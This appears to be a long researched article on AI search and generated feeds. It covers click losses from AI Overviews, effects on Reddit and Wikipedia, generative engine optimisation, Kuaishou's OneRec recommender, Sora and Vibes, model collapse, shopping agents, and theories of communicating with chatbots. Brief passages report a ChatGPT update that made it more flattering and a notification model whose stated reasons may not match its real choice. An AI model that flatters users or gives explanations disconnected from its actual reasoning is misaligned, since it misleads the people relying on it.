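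Google replies that its AI features bring people to the Web. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that they send "billions of clicks to websites every week" and make people search more. By October he was reporting the strongest growth in queries for five years, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Total clicks can rise while clicks per search fall, if people search enough. Agarwal and Sen observed overviews on about 42 percent of searches. If those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as the rest, a 38 percent cut in their clicks lowers clicks per search by about 16 percent overall, and Google would need about 19 percent more searches to keep total clicks level. Searching did not increase in the experiment, but two weeks is too short to capture habits that form over years. Pichai did not say how many clicks the same searches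 would have produced without AI, so his figure does not show whether the features raise or lower total clicks.

Google has also claimed that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In a later article on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that people who clicked after seeing an overview did not stay longer on the sites they visited than people who had not seen one, and were no less likely to leave immediately.

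Clicks on advertisements did not change in the experiment, so overviews seem to have reduced visits to websites without reducing Google's income much. AI Mode has been less profitable. Google's search revenue growth slowed for a second consecutive quarter in autumn 2026, and Southern (2026), in *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why*, lists lower earnings from AI Mode among the reasons given.

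### Which sources the answers cite

Answer engines still depend heavily on user-generated content. In Pew Research Center's data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most cited sites in summaries. Together they made up 15 percent of the sources in summaries and 17 percent of ordinary results. Government sites made up 6 percent of the sources in summaries, compared with 2 percent of ordinary results. News sites made up 5 percent of each.

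A later audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), covered 55,393 queries in March and April 2026. Nearly 30 percent of the domains that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Query fan-out would produce this pattern, since a page can rank well for a related query that the person never typed. Some sites that miss the first page can therefore still appear in an overview, but site owners can no longer judge a page's visibility by its position in the results.

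The audit also found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims in the overviews. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who follows the link cannot confirm it. If unsupported claims occurred at random, about 44 percent of overviews with five claims would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain overviews, which would make the share lower.

Sadeddine and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which a system links to a page that merely repeats what another page reported first. The link supports the claim but sends the visitor to the copy instead of the original. A ranked list of pages has the same weakness, but its readers can often see both.

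In its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells people to check important information by clicking the links. People may check more often when the answer matters, as with a medical question, but the 1 percent click rate in the browsing data suggests that few check regularly.

### More comments on Reddit

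In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) found that people commented more in Reddit communities that Google's AI Overviews could cite. By contrast, some Reddit shareholders alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that the company had played down how much traffic it was losing to Google's AI features.

Peibo Zhang and his co-authors tested whether AI Overviews affect commenting on Reddit. Ordinary search results can include Reddit's adult communities, but Google's rules bar AI Overviews from citing them. If overviews affect commenting, the gap in commenting between adult and general communities should therefore change once overviews arrive. The researchers followed 70,683 general and 34,329 adult communities from January 2024 to July 2025, and treated 15 August 2024, when Google extended overviews to six more countries, as the starting date.

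| Average comments per community per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without overviews. On that assumption, the effect is 9.2 plus 3.4, or 12.6 comments a day, which is 12.0 percent of the earlier daily number in general communities. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent.

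Smaller communities gained the most proportionally. Comments rose by 56 percent in communities with 239 to 2,080 subscribers and by 49 percent in those with fewer than 239, but by only 10 percent in those with more than 12,385. Zhang and his co-authors think that overviews lead people to "hidden gems" they would not have found through ordinary search or Reddit's own feed. In absolute numbers, though, the largest communities gained 35 comments a day each, and the smallest gained less than one.

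The researchers then used a language model to sort the communities into two types. In the first, people could get most of the value by reading posts, as with sports scores, while the second depended on discussion, as with relationship advice. Discussion communities gained 17.6 comments a day and the others 7.7. The researchers think this is because a summary can replace a post that states a fact, but can only draw people to a discussion. AI Mode, which lets users converse with the search engine, seems to have removed the discussion communities' advantage. After it launched worldwide in August 2025, the estimated gain fell to between four and five comments a day for both types.

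The fall in the adult communities accounts for more than a quarter of the main effect. If those communities were declining for unrelated reasons, the estimate is too high. Reddit was also expanding automatic translation in this period, which may have helped general communities more. When the researchers tested for such differences, the effect on comments remained statistically significant only if unrelated changes in the gap between the groups stayed below 30 percent of the largest such change before the launch, a narrow margin. The sharp drop after AI Mode arrived is harder to explain by slow trends of this kind and supports the researchers' view that the design of the search page matters.

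The study found no clear effect on the number of new Reddit posts, so people seem to have commented in existing discussions more than they started new ones.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Wikipedia deals in facts that are easy to summarise, so it should lose more traffic to AI summaries than Reddit does. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimated that AI Overviews cut visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. From March to August 2024, Google showed overviews in the US but not yet in India, Indonesia, Japan or Brazil, so the researchers compared 52,262 English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions. Articles on culture lost the most visits, and those on science and technology lost far fewer.

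The 15 percent estimate is less secure than it looks, because Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan compared numbers of views, not percentages. The average English article fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, or 17 percent. The average across the other four languages fell from about 153 to 133, or about 14 percent. Subtracting the 20 views lost in the other languages from the 242 lost in English attributes nearly the whole English decline to Google, while subtracting the percentages attributes only about 3 points to it. The researchers prefer absolute numbers because a site's income depends on them, and because percentages can give too much weight to pages that few people read. But a general loss of interest in Wikipedia would surely take more views from a page with 1,458 than from a page with 153.

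The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also reported a decline in October 2025, when visits by people had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. It blamed AI answers and social media, since younger people increasingly look for information on video platforms. The foundation feared that fewer visits would lead to fewer volunteers and donations. However, visits are a poor measure of editing, because someone who only wants the date of a battle is unlikely to rewrite the article, although a few such visitors do correct a mistake and come back.

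Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, offers clearer evidence of a fall in posting. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, who found that posting fell 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. Their comparison groups included similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The votes that new posts received did not change significantly, so the drop was not limited to the worst questions. Posting had already been declining, and some users blame strict moderation, but that would not explain a sudden drop relative to the other sites.

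Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found no comparable decline on Reddit and attributed this to stronger social ties among its users. A programmer who wants working code has little reason to wait for a stranger's answer if a chatbot supplies one at once. But that exchange is private, so the next person with the same problem finds no public answer, and a search engine has nothing new to retrieve.

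### Who still has a reason to publish

Sadeddine and colleagues argue that if people stop visiting websites, news sites will lose advertising and subscriptions, Wikipedia will lose donors, and other site owners will no longer know whether anyone reads their pages. Some will then publish less, they argue, and answer engines will run short of material.

How likely this is depends on what writers get from publishing. A newspaper has to pay its reporters, so it needs income from visits or another source. People on forums mostly write without pay and want replies, which the Reddit study suggests they were still getting. There is also some reason to be cautious about predictions of harm. Publishers had complained that Google News took their readers, but when Google closed it in Spain in 2014, its former users read about 20 percent less news overall. However, Google News showed a headline and a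 sentence or two, while an AI Overview may leave readers with nothing more to look up.

Google has responded partly by changing its links. In May 2026 it added suggestions for further reading and more first-hand views from public discussions (PPC Land, 2026). In October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more information about sources. Nobody has yet published an independent test of whether these changes brought back many visitors.

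Google is also giving site owners a way to keep their pages out of AI answers, and planned to test it in the United Kingdom first. In Stronach's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*, the competition lawyer Tim Cowen objects that this does not help publishers earn money from their work. Agarwal and Sen doubt that it will restore traffic. If one newspaper withdraws its article on a court case, Google can still write a summary from other newspapers, and readers will still have little reason to click. Withdrawal would work better if most publishers did it together, but each gains by staying in while the others leave.

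Paying publishers for each citation or click would also bring them little, since links in overviews produced only about 8 percent of the clicks in the experiment. Licences pay publishers more directly, but large publishers can negotiate them more easily. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, and the education company Chegg sued Google over its summaries in 2025.

### Optimising pages for answers

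Generative engine optimisation (GEO), the successor to search engine optimisation, is the practice of getting AI answers to cite a page or mention a product. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 paper. They measured a page's visibility by how much of an answer's text cited it, giving earlier sentences more weight, and then rewrote pages to see which changes raised it. Adding statistics, quotations and references raised visibility by up to 40 percent, while repeating keywords, a common tactic in the 1990s, did little. Adding references made pages that ranked fifth in ordinary search much more visible, but on average it made pages that ranked first less visible.

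These results came mostly from a test system that always received the same five pages. In practice, a search engine has to retrieve a page before it can use it in an answer. This is why Google argues that GEO is still search engine optimisation. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide that it said would include some "mythbusting" of GEO. The guide says site owners don't need to create special files for AI, cut pages into small pieces or rewrite their text to suit a model. It also treats publishing a page for every query that fan-out might produce as spam if the aim is to manipulate answers.

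Google knows its system best, but it would also want to discourage tricks that worked. Consultants have an interest in selling something new. Search Engine Journal advises site owners to cover subjects in depth, because fan-out produces queries that the usual keyword tools do not list. This advice is closer to Google's than either side's rhetoric suggests.

The larger change is that optimisers can now succeed without attracting visits, which used to be the reason for seeking a high position. A company that sells weedkiller can profit when an answer recommends its brand, even if nobody clicks. A newspaper cited in an answer gets very little unless readers click through. GEO is therefore worth more to sellers than to publishers, and sellers can pursue it on other people's sites. Because answers draw on forum discussions, the weedkiller company has a reason to plant praise for its product in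 a gardening community. Google says that such "inauthentic mentions" are less effective than they seem and that its systems block spam. The community's volunteer moderators still have to find and remove the posts, and a reader who sees only the summary may never learn that the recommendation came from a new account.

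## 2024 to 2026: feeds of generated content and recommenders that generate

In the early 2020s, feeds recommended posts made by people. Some platforms now choose what to recommend using a model that works much like the ones behind chatbots, and many of the videos it can recommend are AI-generated.

### How a recommender generates a code

A generative recommender gives each video a short code of several tokens, called a semantic ID, and recommends the next video by generating its code token by token. A single token per video would not work because a language model picks tokens from a fixed vocabulary, while a video platform may hold billions of videos and receives new ones every second. *A Survey on Sequential Recommendation* (2024) identifies TIGER, introduced in 2023, as the first model to recommend by generating semantic IDs.

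Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with about 400 million daily users, explains its method in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Software describes each video by a long list of numbers, based on its images, speech and caption and on which videos appeal to the same people. It sorts the videos into clusters, 8,192 in one version, and a video's first token is the number of its nearest cluster. The software then subtracts the centre of that cluster from the video's numbers, sorts the remainders into clusters to get the second token, and repeats this step to get the third.

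Suppose two numbers describe each video, and a video about unblocking a dishwasher has the numbers (7.3, 2.6). The nearest centre is cluster 5's, at (7, 2), which leaves a remainder of (0.3, 0.6). In the second round, the centre nearest to that remainder is number 2, at (0.5, 0.5), which leaves (−0.2, 0.1). In the third round, the nearest is number 9, so the video's code is 5-2-9. The first token might correspond roughly to home repair and the later ones to narrower subjects, though nobody chooses these meanings. A video about a blocked washing machine might be 5-2-4. A new video gets a code before anyone has watched it, so the model can recommend it to people who liked videos with similar codes.

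To make a recommendation, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, takes in the user's viewing history as a sequence and estimates how likely each token is to come next. As with text, multiplying the estimates for a code's tokens gives the probability of the whole code.

Suppose someone has been watching repair and baking videos. The model gives a 60 percent probability to a first token of 5, for repair, and 40 percent to an 8, for baking. The best code beginning with 5 is 5-2-9, whose second and third tokens have probabilities of 50 and 40 percent, so the whole code has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.12. The best code beginning with 8 is 8-1-4, at 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.25. The baking video is more probable overall, even though its first token was less likely. The software therefore extends many partial codes at once, a method called beam search, and OneRec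 finishes with 512 codes.

A generative recommender still selects from a catalogue. The codes it generates are useless unless they belong to videos, whereas a chatbot's sentence can be useful even if nobody has written it before. With 8,192 values for each token, there are about 550 billion possible codes, and most don't belong to any video. When Kuaishou's engineers trained OneRec to favour videos that people would like, more than half of the codes it generated were invalid. They added a reward for valid codes, which raised the valid share to 95 percent.

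### What OneRec replaced

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) presents OneRec as a replacement for the usual series of stages, in which one model finds candidates and others rank them. In the first live test on Kuaishou's main feeds, however, OneRec handled only about a quarter of requests. To save computing power at busy times, Kuaishou had been answering these requests with results left over from users' earlier ones. The old system continued to handle all other requests.

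The engineers used a week-long test on 5 percent of traffic to measure how much longer people stayed in the app. They also ran a smaller comparison with a version of the old system that made fresh recommendations for every request.

| Change in time spent in the app | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec alone | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| OneRec plus a model that scores its choices | +0.54% | +1.24% |
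| The same, compared with the old system without leftovers | +0.20% | +0.55% |

More than half of the improvement therefore came from no longer showing people stale results. OneRec alone matched the old system on time spent, but people liked about 2 percent fewer videos. The rest of the gain required a second model to score OneRec's candidates, which brings back a ranking step. The stronger case for OneRec is cost, since Kuaishou says it costs 10.6 percent as much as the old pipeline. All these figures are Kuaishou's own, and the company counts even a 0.1 percent change in time spent as significant.

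The scoring model replaces a fixed list of weights for likes, comments and viewing time with a score that a neural network learns for each user. Kuaishou's staff still decide what the score should reward, much as X's staff choose the value of a reply. When the engineers rewarded only predicted viewing, watch time rose by about 6 percent over the old system, but people viewed about 14 percent fewer videos. OneRec also showed more clips from "viral content farms", accounts that recut other people's videos, unless the engineers filtered them out. They limited the share of such clips and reduced the reward for any above the limit, which cut the clips' exposure by 9.59 percent without reducing viewing time.

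OneRec also inherits the old system's choices, because it first learns from videos that the old system showed people. Later training with rewards is meant to overcome this limit.

Other companies use parts of the same design. *PLUM* (2025) tested generated codes at YouTube, but only to find candidates. Google, Kuaishou and Meta also feed semantic IDs into conventional ranking models, which helps with new items, according to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026). *Gryphon-v2* (2026) lists related systems for shopping, live-streaming and advertising.

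A model that handles both codes and words can also explain its choices. *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for Kuaishou's phone notifications that generates a video's code and then writes a message to go with it. The paper presents the message as an explanation of the recommendation, but the model writes it after choosing the video, so it may give an attractive reason that had little to do with the choice. Alternatively, the model can reason in words before choosing. *OneRec-Think* (2026) reports that this increased time in the app by 0.159 percent, but Lin and colleagues consider such reasoning too computationally demanding to run on a large scale.

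### Vibes, Sora and the cost of filling a feed

Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of AI-generated video in September 2025. Meta added Vibes to its AI app on 25 September, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced the Sora app five days later. In both, people could generate a short video from a prompt and post it for others to watch or rework. Sora users could also let friends use their face and voice in videos. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether TikTok's format could work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot". The videos count as user-generated content because they began with people's prompts, although the user might contribute only a sentence.

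Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store, but OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, which stopped working on 26 April. 腾讯科技's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, a Chinese article about failed AI apps, attributes the closure to falling downloads and the app's daily use of computing power. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) also gives computing as the reason. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks about passing the technology to a start-up that would sell it to film-makers.

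Computing costs matter so much here because they shift the expense of making videos from users to the platform. YouTube pays to store and deliver user-generated videos, but the people who post them pay for the cameras and do the work. OpenAI had to pay to generate every video on Sora, including those nobody watched. If a video costs 50 cents to generate and each view earns a tenth of a cent from advertising, the video needs 500 views to cover its cost. On most services, the typical post gets far fewer. Cheaper computing would help, but people would also have to want a feed made up entirely of generated videos.

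Meta can bear such costs more easily and has continued. It tested Vibes as a separate app in early 2026. In July it launched Pocket, a tool for making small games from written instructions, with a feed of games by other users (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). Pocket was available across the US by late August (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*).

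Kuaishou makes money from AI video by selling a video generator, Kling, and lets the results compete with everything else in its feed. In *二季度可灵AI营收增超200%*, a report on the company's results, 王 (2026) puts Kling's revenue at over 850 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier but only about 2.4 percent of Kuaishou's total. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said AI was making comic dramas, a type of animated serial, cheaper to produce. He expected 500,000 of them on the app in 2026, up from 60,000 in 2025.

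Kuaishou's advertising system can generate new material when existing ads do not match users' interests well, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), a summary of the company's third-quarter results. An ordinary recommender, by contrast, can only show the closest existing match. The report describes generation only for advertisements, where someone is already paying for the result.

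### AI-made posts in ordinary feeds

Most people encounter AI-made videos among other posts. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. They examined the top 30 results by hand. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-made imagery, but the researchers found only 13 such posts on Instagram.

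The researchers measured these shares in search results rather than feeds because a feed depends so much on what its owner has watched. Someone who lingers on AI videos will see more of them than someone who skips them. The shares therefore don't measure how much of an average person's feed is AI-made. The study also covers only a few days and a few subjects, some of which especially attract people who make AI videos.

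Accounts that post mainly AI-made material, apparently with much of the work automated, supplied over 80 percent of the AI content in TikTok's results. Natalia Stanusch and her colleagues discuss the description of this strategy as a "brute force" attack on recommendation algorithms, in which accounts post in bulk and hope that something catches on. An interest-based feed makes this worthwhile because a video can spread even if its author has no followers. Suppose each video has a one in a thousand chance of reaching a large audience. Someone who posts once a week for four weeks has a 0.4 percent chance of at least one success, while an account that posts 30 videos a day for a month has a 59 percent chance.

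AI-written text has also spread, but unevenly across sites. Zhen Sun and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it classified as AI-written rose from about 2 percent to 37 percent on Medium and 39 percent on Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 percent on Reddit. Detectors make mistakes, especially with edited text, but errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Reddit's volunteer moderators may account for part of the difference, since many of its communities ban AI-written posts.

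In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected policies from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI-made content, and the others relied on general rules. Most platforms with explicit rules applied existing bans, such as those on harassment, to AI content and also covered disclosure. Fewer covered who owns AI-made work or may earn money from it, and these were mainly sites for creative work or sharing knowledge. The policies predate Vibes and Sora, so some have probably changed.

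Lan Gao and her colleagues studied platforms' written policies, not their enforcement. Stanusch's team found labels on only about half of the AI content on TikTok and on three of the 13 posts on Instagram. Instagram's website did not display the official label at all. TikTok requires labels only on realistic material, but that exception explains few of the missing labels, because over 80 percent of the AI content looked photographic. Many platforms also have mixed incentives because they offer tools for making the content they are supposed to label.

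### When generated posts become training data

Web crawlers collect unlabelled AI-made posts along with everything else, and developers may then train new models on them. In a much-cited article in *Nature* in July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned of "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first model's output, and repeated the process. The later models produced more errors and repetition. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

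Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a corpus of 1,000 is about repairing church organs. A model learns the corpus's proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, which replace the originals. The chance that none of them is about organ repair is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and once the subject is gone it cannot return. After ten rounds, the chance that it is gone is about 84 percent. Real models also make errors, which later models learn.

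The result depends heavily on throwing away the human text. Shumailov and his colleagues found much less damage when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, tested a more realistic case, in which each generation's output joins the earlier data instead of replacing it. Performance then stayed fairly stable in their tests with text, images and molecules. They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to noisy data. If E is the first model's error and every generation adds the same amount of data, the error after n generations is:

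Replacing the data: n × E

Adding to the data: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and at most 1.55 times in the second. In the second case it never exceeds 1.65 times the original, however many generations follow.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their mathematical model, if even one training example in a thousand is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop improving the model. The two results are compatible, because an error can stay within limits without continuing to shrink. The practical effect depends on how much the synthetic examples differ from real ones. Developers now train successful models on trillions of tokens of rewritten web text, but they choose the source pages and check the output, and neither calculation accounts for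 those steps.

People also select generated material when they post it, since someone may make four pictures and share only the best. Damien Ferbach and colleagues showed mathematically that repeated training on such selections pushes a model towards whatever people prefer, as preference training does. This can improve the pictures but also make them more alike. Mixing in real data keeps the process more stable. This process extends Meyer's "recursive algorithmization of taste", because the pictures people judge now come from an earlier version of the model.

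Archives of the Web from before 2022 will continue to supply human writing, so a complete collapse is unlikely. But they contain nothing about what happened later. If programmers no longer discuss new programming languages in public, old forum posts will not cover those languages.

### Agents that choose for users

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as comparing dishwashers and ordering one. It could also go through someone's feed and pass on only their friends' posts. Piccardi's experiments on X, in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts down the feed, show that outside software can reorder a feed without the platform's help. The researchers chose the rule for reordering posts, but a user could give an agent a rule in one sentence.

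Whether platforms will allow this is less certain. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) look for an answer in earlier software that promised to act for its users, including ad blockers and spam filters. Ad blockers began with public block lists that volunteers maintained and anyone could copy and change. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus started letting some advertisements through by default and charging large advertisers for this. In 2019 Google, which sells advertising, announced new rules that limited how Chrome extensions could intercept a page's requests, though they did not ban ad blockers. Google cited security and speed. Firefox kept the older method, so people can still use the strongest blockers if they switch browsers.

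David Gamba and his co-authors call this "depoliticization", in which a technical standard settles a question that people could otherwise dispute. They argue that it can happen even while a service improves. Spam filters, for example, made inboxes much cleaner, while organised opposition to how companies define spam collapsed. Many users would accept that exchange, but not a small organisation whose newsletters end up in spam folders. Their four cases cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that good results for individuals do not prove that users have kept control.

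The paper argues that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools, follows the same pattern. Anthropic released it in late 2024 and later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose governing board consists of platform providers, with no formal seat for user groups. However, the standard is open, so developers can use it without joining the board, and some agents don't need it because they operate websites as a person would. Platforms can resist these agents too. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself, while Perplexity argued that the agent should have the same access as the person it worked for.

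An agent that bypasses the platform's ranking still has to rank things itself, and it may return one dishwasher where a search page would show dozens. Manufacturers would then have to satisfy the agent's developer, who may also sell advertising, as OpenAI does. In the terms of Wojtowicz et al., an agent gives people more control over their attention only if it puts more weight on their interests than the feed did. People could enforce this by switching agents, provided they can take their saved preferences with them and the shops and feeds they use allow more than one agent.

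## The dispute since 2022 over whether people communicate through AI or with it

When a search engine leads someone to a forum post about a blocked dishwasher, the advice comes from whoever wrote the post. Scholars disagree about where the same advice comes from when a chatbot gives it. Some hold that the user is still drawing on what other people have written, while others hold that the user is now communicating with the chatbot itself. The answer affects whom people blame for a mistake, whom they credit for a discovery, and which older technologies lawmakers treat as precedents.

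### Generation as a new way to use the Web

The media theorist Lev Manovich starts from his own habits in *From Recommendations to Generation* (Manovich, 2024). He almost never searches YouTube, but refreshes its home page, probably hundreds of times a day, to see what it recommends. He likes image generators for the same reason, because he can tell the software roughly what he wants without having to choose every line and colour.

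Manovich places these habits in a short history of the Web. The Web gave people far more material than they could look through. Search engines helped, but people had to specify what they wanted. Recommender systems, which Amazon introduced in 1996, instead worked from what people liked. Generators apply the same idea to making things. Someone who asks for a picture of a street in the evening doesn't have to describe the light, because the model has learned from earlier pictures how colours look at that hour. Manovich concludes that generative AI is "a new type of software for using the web", and that it is a mistake to focus on whether it is creative.

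Manovich's point about evening light is his strongest. A ten-word prompt cannot specify a whole picture, so most of the detail has to come from the training data. His comparison with recommendation is weaker. He says that both systems offer practically endless possibilities, but a recommender can only offer items that somebody has already made, while a generator samples a new one. He accepts that the analogy is imperfect and points out that recommenders suggest more of the same medium, such as songs to people who listen to songs, whereas people mostly direct generators with words.

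His conclusion also assumes, without defending it, that the model adds little to what it learned from the archive. If the model adds more, generation is not simply a use of the archive. A novelist depends on the books she has read, but we don't describe reading her novel as a way of using those books.

### Print, markets and bureaucracies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, had already argued for something close to that premise. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish imitation, which passes on what other people have found out, from innovation, which finds out new things through contact with the world. They argue that language models are very good at imitation and make it easier, as writing and print did.

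In one of their tests, people and models had to choose an object for holding a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. A coffee lid is associated with coffee but wouldn't help, while a plant pot would. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in 85 percent of such problems, but the models did much worse and tended to pick objects like the lid. The models were from the time of GPT-3.5, so the results don't show how well current models would do, though the distinction between imitation and innovation remains more relevant than the test.

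Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, widened the comparison. They call writing, print and Internet search cultural technologies because these give people access to information that others have created. They call markets, bureaucracies and elections social technologies because these condense information about huge numbers of people into a form that can be used. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, for example, the price of tin rises, and a manufacturer can use less of it in response without ever hearing about the mine. The price leaves out nearly everything else, including any pollution that nobody has to pay for.

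According to Farrell and colleagues, a large model both condenses an enormous body of text into estimates of which words are likely to follow which and lets people transform that material, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. They also argue that large models are not agents, which perceive and act on a changing world, revise their ideas as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Large models, they write, "simply sample and generate text and images".

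The comparison with social technologies does not by itself show that a model cannot be an agent. A tax office condenses information about millions of people into categories, but it also makes plans and carries them out. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that the staff do the planning. Their argument would then depend entirely on the claim that models cannot plan or act, which was easier to defend in early 2025. Since then, companies have used models as agents that run programs, use websites and respond to the results. They also train models on tasks that a program can check, which rewards answers that work, whether or not they resemble the training text.

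The comparison is more useful for finding conflicts of interest. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, describe how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. The owners of grain elevators bought from farmers by grade, then mixed just enough good grain into a poorer batch to sell it at a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how a system that looked technical worked against them. The quality filters that select training text also sort other people's work into grades, and writers have even less chance than the farmers did of seeing how their work scored.

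### A relationship with the authors

In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that language models create social relations between their users and the people who wrote the training text. Because software mediates these relations, users have the illusion that they are dealing with "just the machine". Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in indirect contact with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies.

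Shalizi, a statistician, explained the technical basis in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025). A language model estimates how text in its corpus tends to continue, and the prompt determines which continuations are relevant. Suppose 1,000 letters in the corpus begin "Dear hiring manager" and 600 of them continue "I am writing to apply". A model trained only on these letters would give that continuation a probability of about 60 percent. Real prompts often don't appear in the corpus, so the model also has to treat similar beginnings alike. On this account, a chatbot is a new form of information retrieval, and Shalizi compares the worry that it will become an uncontrollable intelligence to nightmares about a library's card catalogue going feral.

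The relationship with authors has a measurable basis. Researchers with access to the model and its corpus can use influence functions to estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document counted slightly more in training. In principle, they could say that one Stack Overflow answer affected a piece of generated code more than another did. Users cannot do this, and most companies do not give outsiders the necessary access.

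Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that preference training makes a model depart from the distribution of its corpus. This deserves more than a footnote, because it means that a company has also decided which continuations it prefers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more flattering without any change in who had written the training text.

### The chatbot as a partner

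The sociologist Elena Esposito accepts that a model owes its abilities to human authors, but draws a different conclusion. She first set out her view in a 2022 book, *Artificial Communication*, and applies it to newer systems in *Answer engines and other communication partners* (Esposito, 2026). She starts from the premise that communication has never required access to anyone's mind. People cannot see into each other's heads and often do not understand their own thoughts, yet they exchange information. Researchers should therefore be able to study communication with a machine without first settling whether the machine understands anything.

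Esposito then looks at what each medium added. In conversation, people can talk only about what at least one of them has in mind. Writing let them communicate with people far away or long dead, and print gave them access to many more authors. Soon there were too many books to look through, so librarians developed catalogues. Search engines automated the catalogue, but people reading a page were still communicating with the person who wrote it. In her words, "One communicates through Google Search, not with Google Search."

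A chatbot breaks this pattern because it fits its reply to the request, often putting the matter in a way no person has before. The user is then not receiving any author's message. Esposito concludes that the system itself is the communication partner. It does not have to be intelligent, because it uses the intelligence that authors put into the training text and users put into their prompts.

Esposito and Farrell and Shalizi disagree less than their wording suggests. A manufacturer who buys tin has a social relation with the miners, because their work affects the price, but does not communicate with them. Similarly, a job applicant can communicate with a chatbot while depending on thousands of earlier letter writers. Those writers did not address the applicant, who cannot identify them or ask what they meant. If "communication" means receiving a message that somebody composed, Esposito is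 right that the applicant is not communicating with those writers. Farrell and Shalizi are also right that the exchange would be impossible without them, and their account is more useful for arguing about who should be paid.

How people assign blame offers some evidence for Esposito's view. She observes that when Google returns a poor result, people blame the source or the person who typed the query, but when a chatbot gives a false answer, they say that it hallucinates. This shows that they treat the chatbot as the origin of the statement, though they may be wrong to do so, since the fault may lie with a forum post in the training data or with the company that trained the model.

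Esposito also uses her theory to explain why false answers persist. She argues that a model must always respond, even when its data are inadequate, and cannot check its response against the world outside those data. The first claim is too strong, because developers can train a model to say it does not have an answer. The second no longer holds for chatbots that can search the Web or run a calculation.

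### When the partner consults a book

Answer engines only partly fit either side of Esposito's distinction. She compares using one to talking "with someone who consults a book" before answering. The engine is the communication partner, but it also gives users access to other people's perspectives. Her main example is Perplexity, which lets users restrict a search to academic databases, news outlets or forums such as Reddit, and choose which company's model writes the answer. It links to the documents it used, so users who care about the exact words can read the originals.

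Esposito thinks these choices help make answers more reliable. Someone with a medical question can select PubMed, a database of medical research, and someone who wants gossip can select Reddit. That is plausible for people who make such choices, though many probably leave the settings alone. Retrieval can also help without any choice by the user, because it adds the relevant passage to the model's input.

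People communicate with the authors only if they follow the links, and Pew Research Center's browsing data suggest that few do. Esposito argues that people still turn to ordinary search when it matters who said something and how, as with personal, scientific or artistic work.

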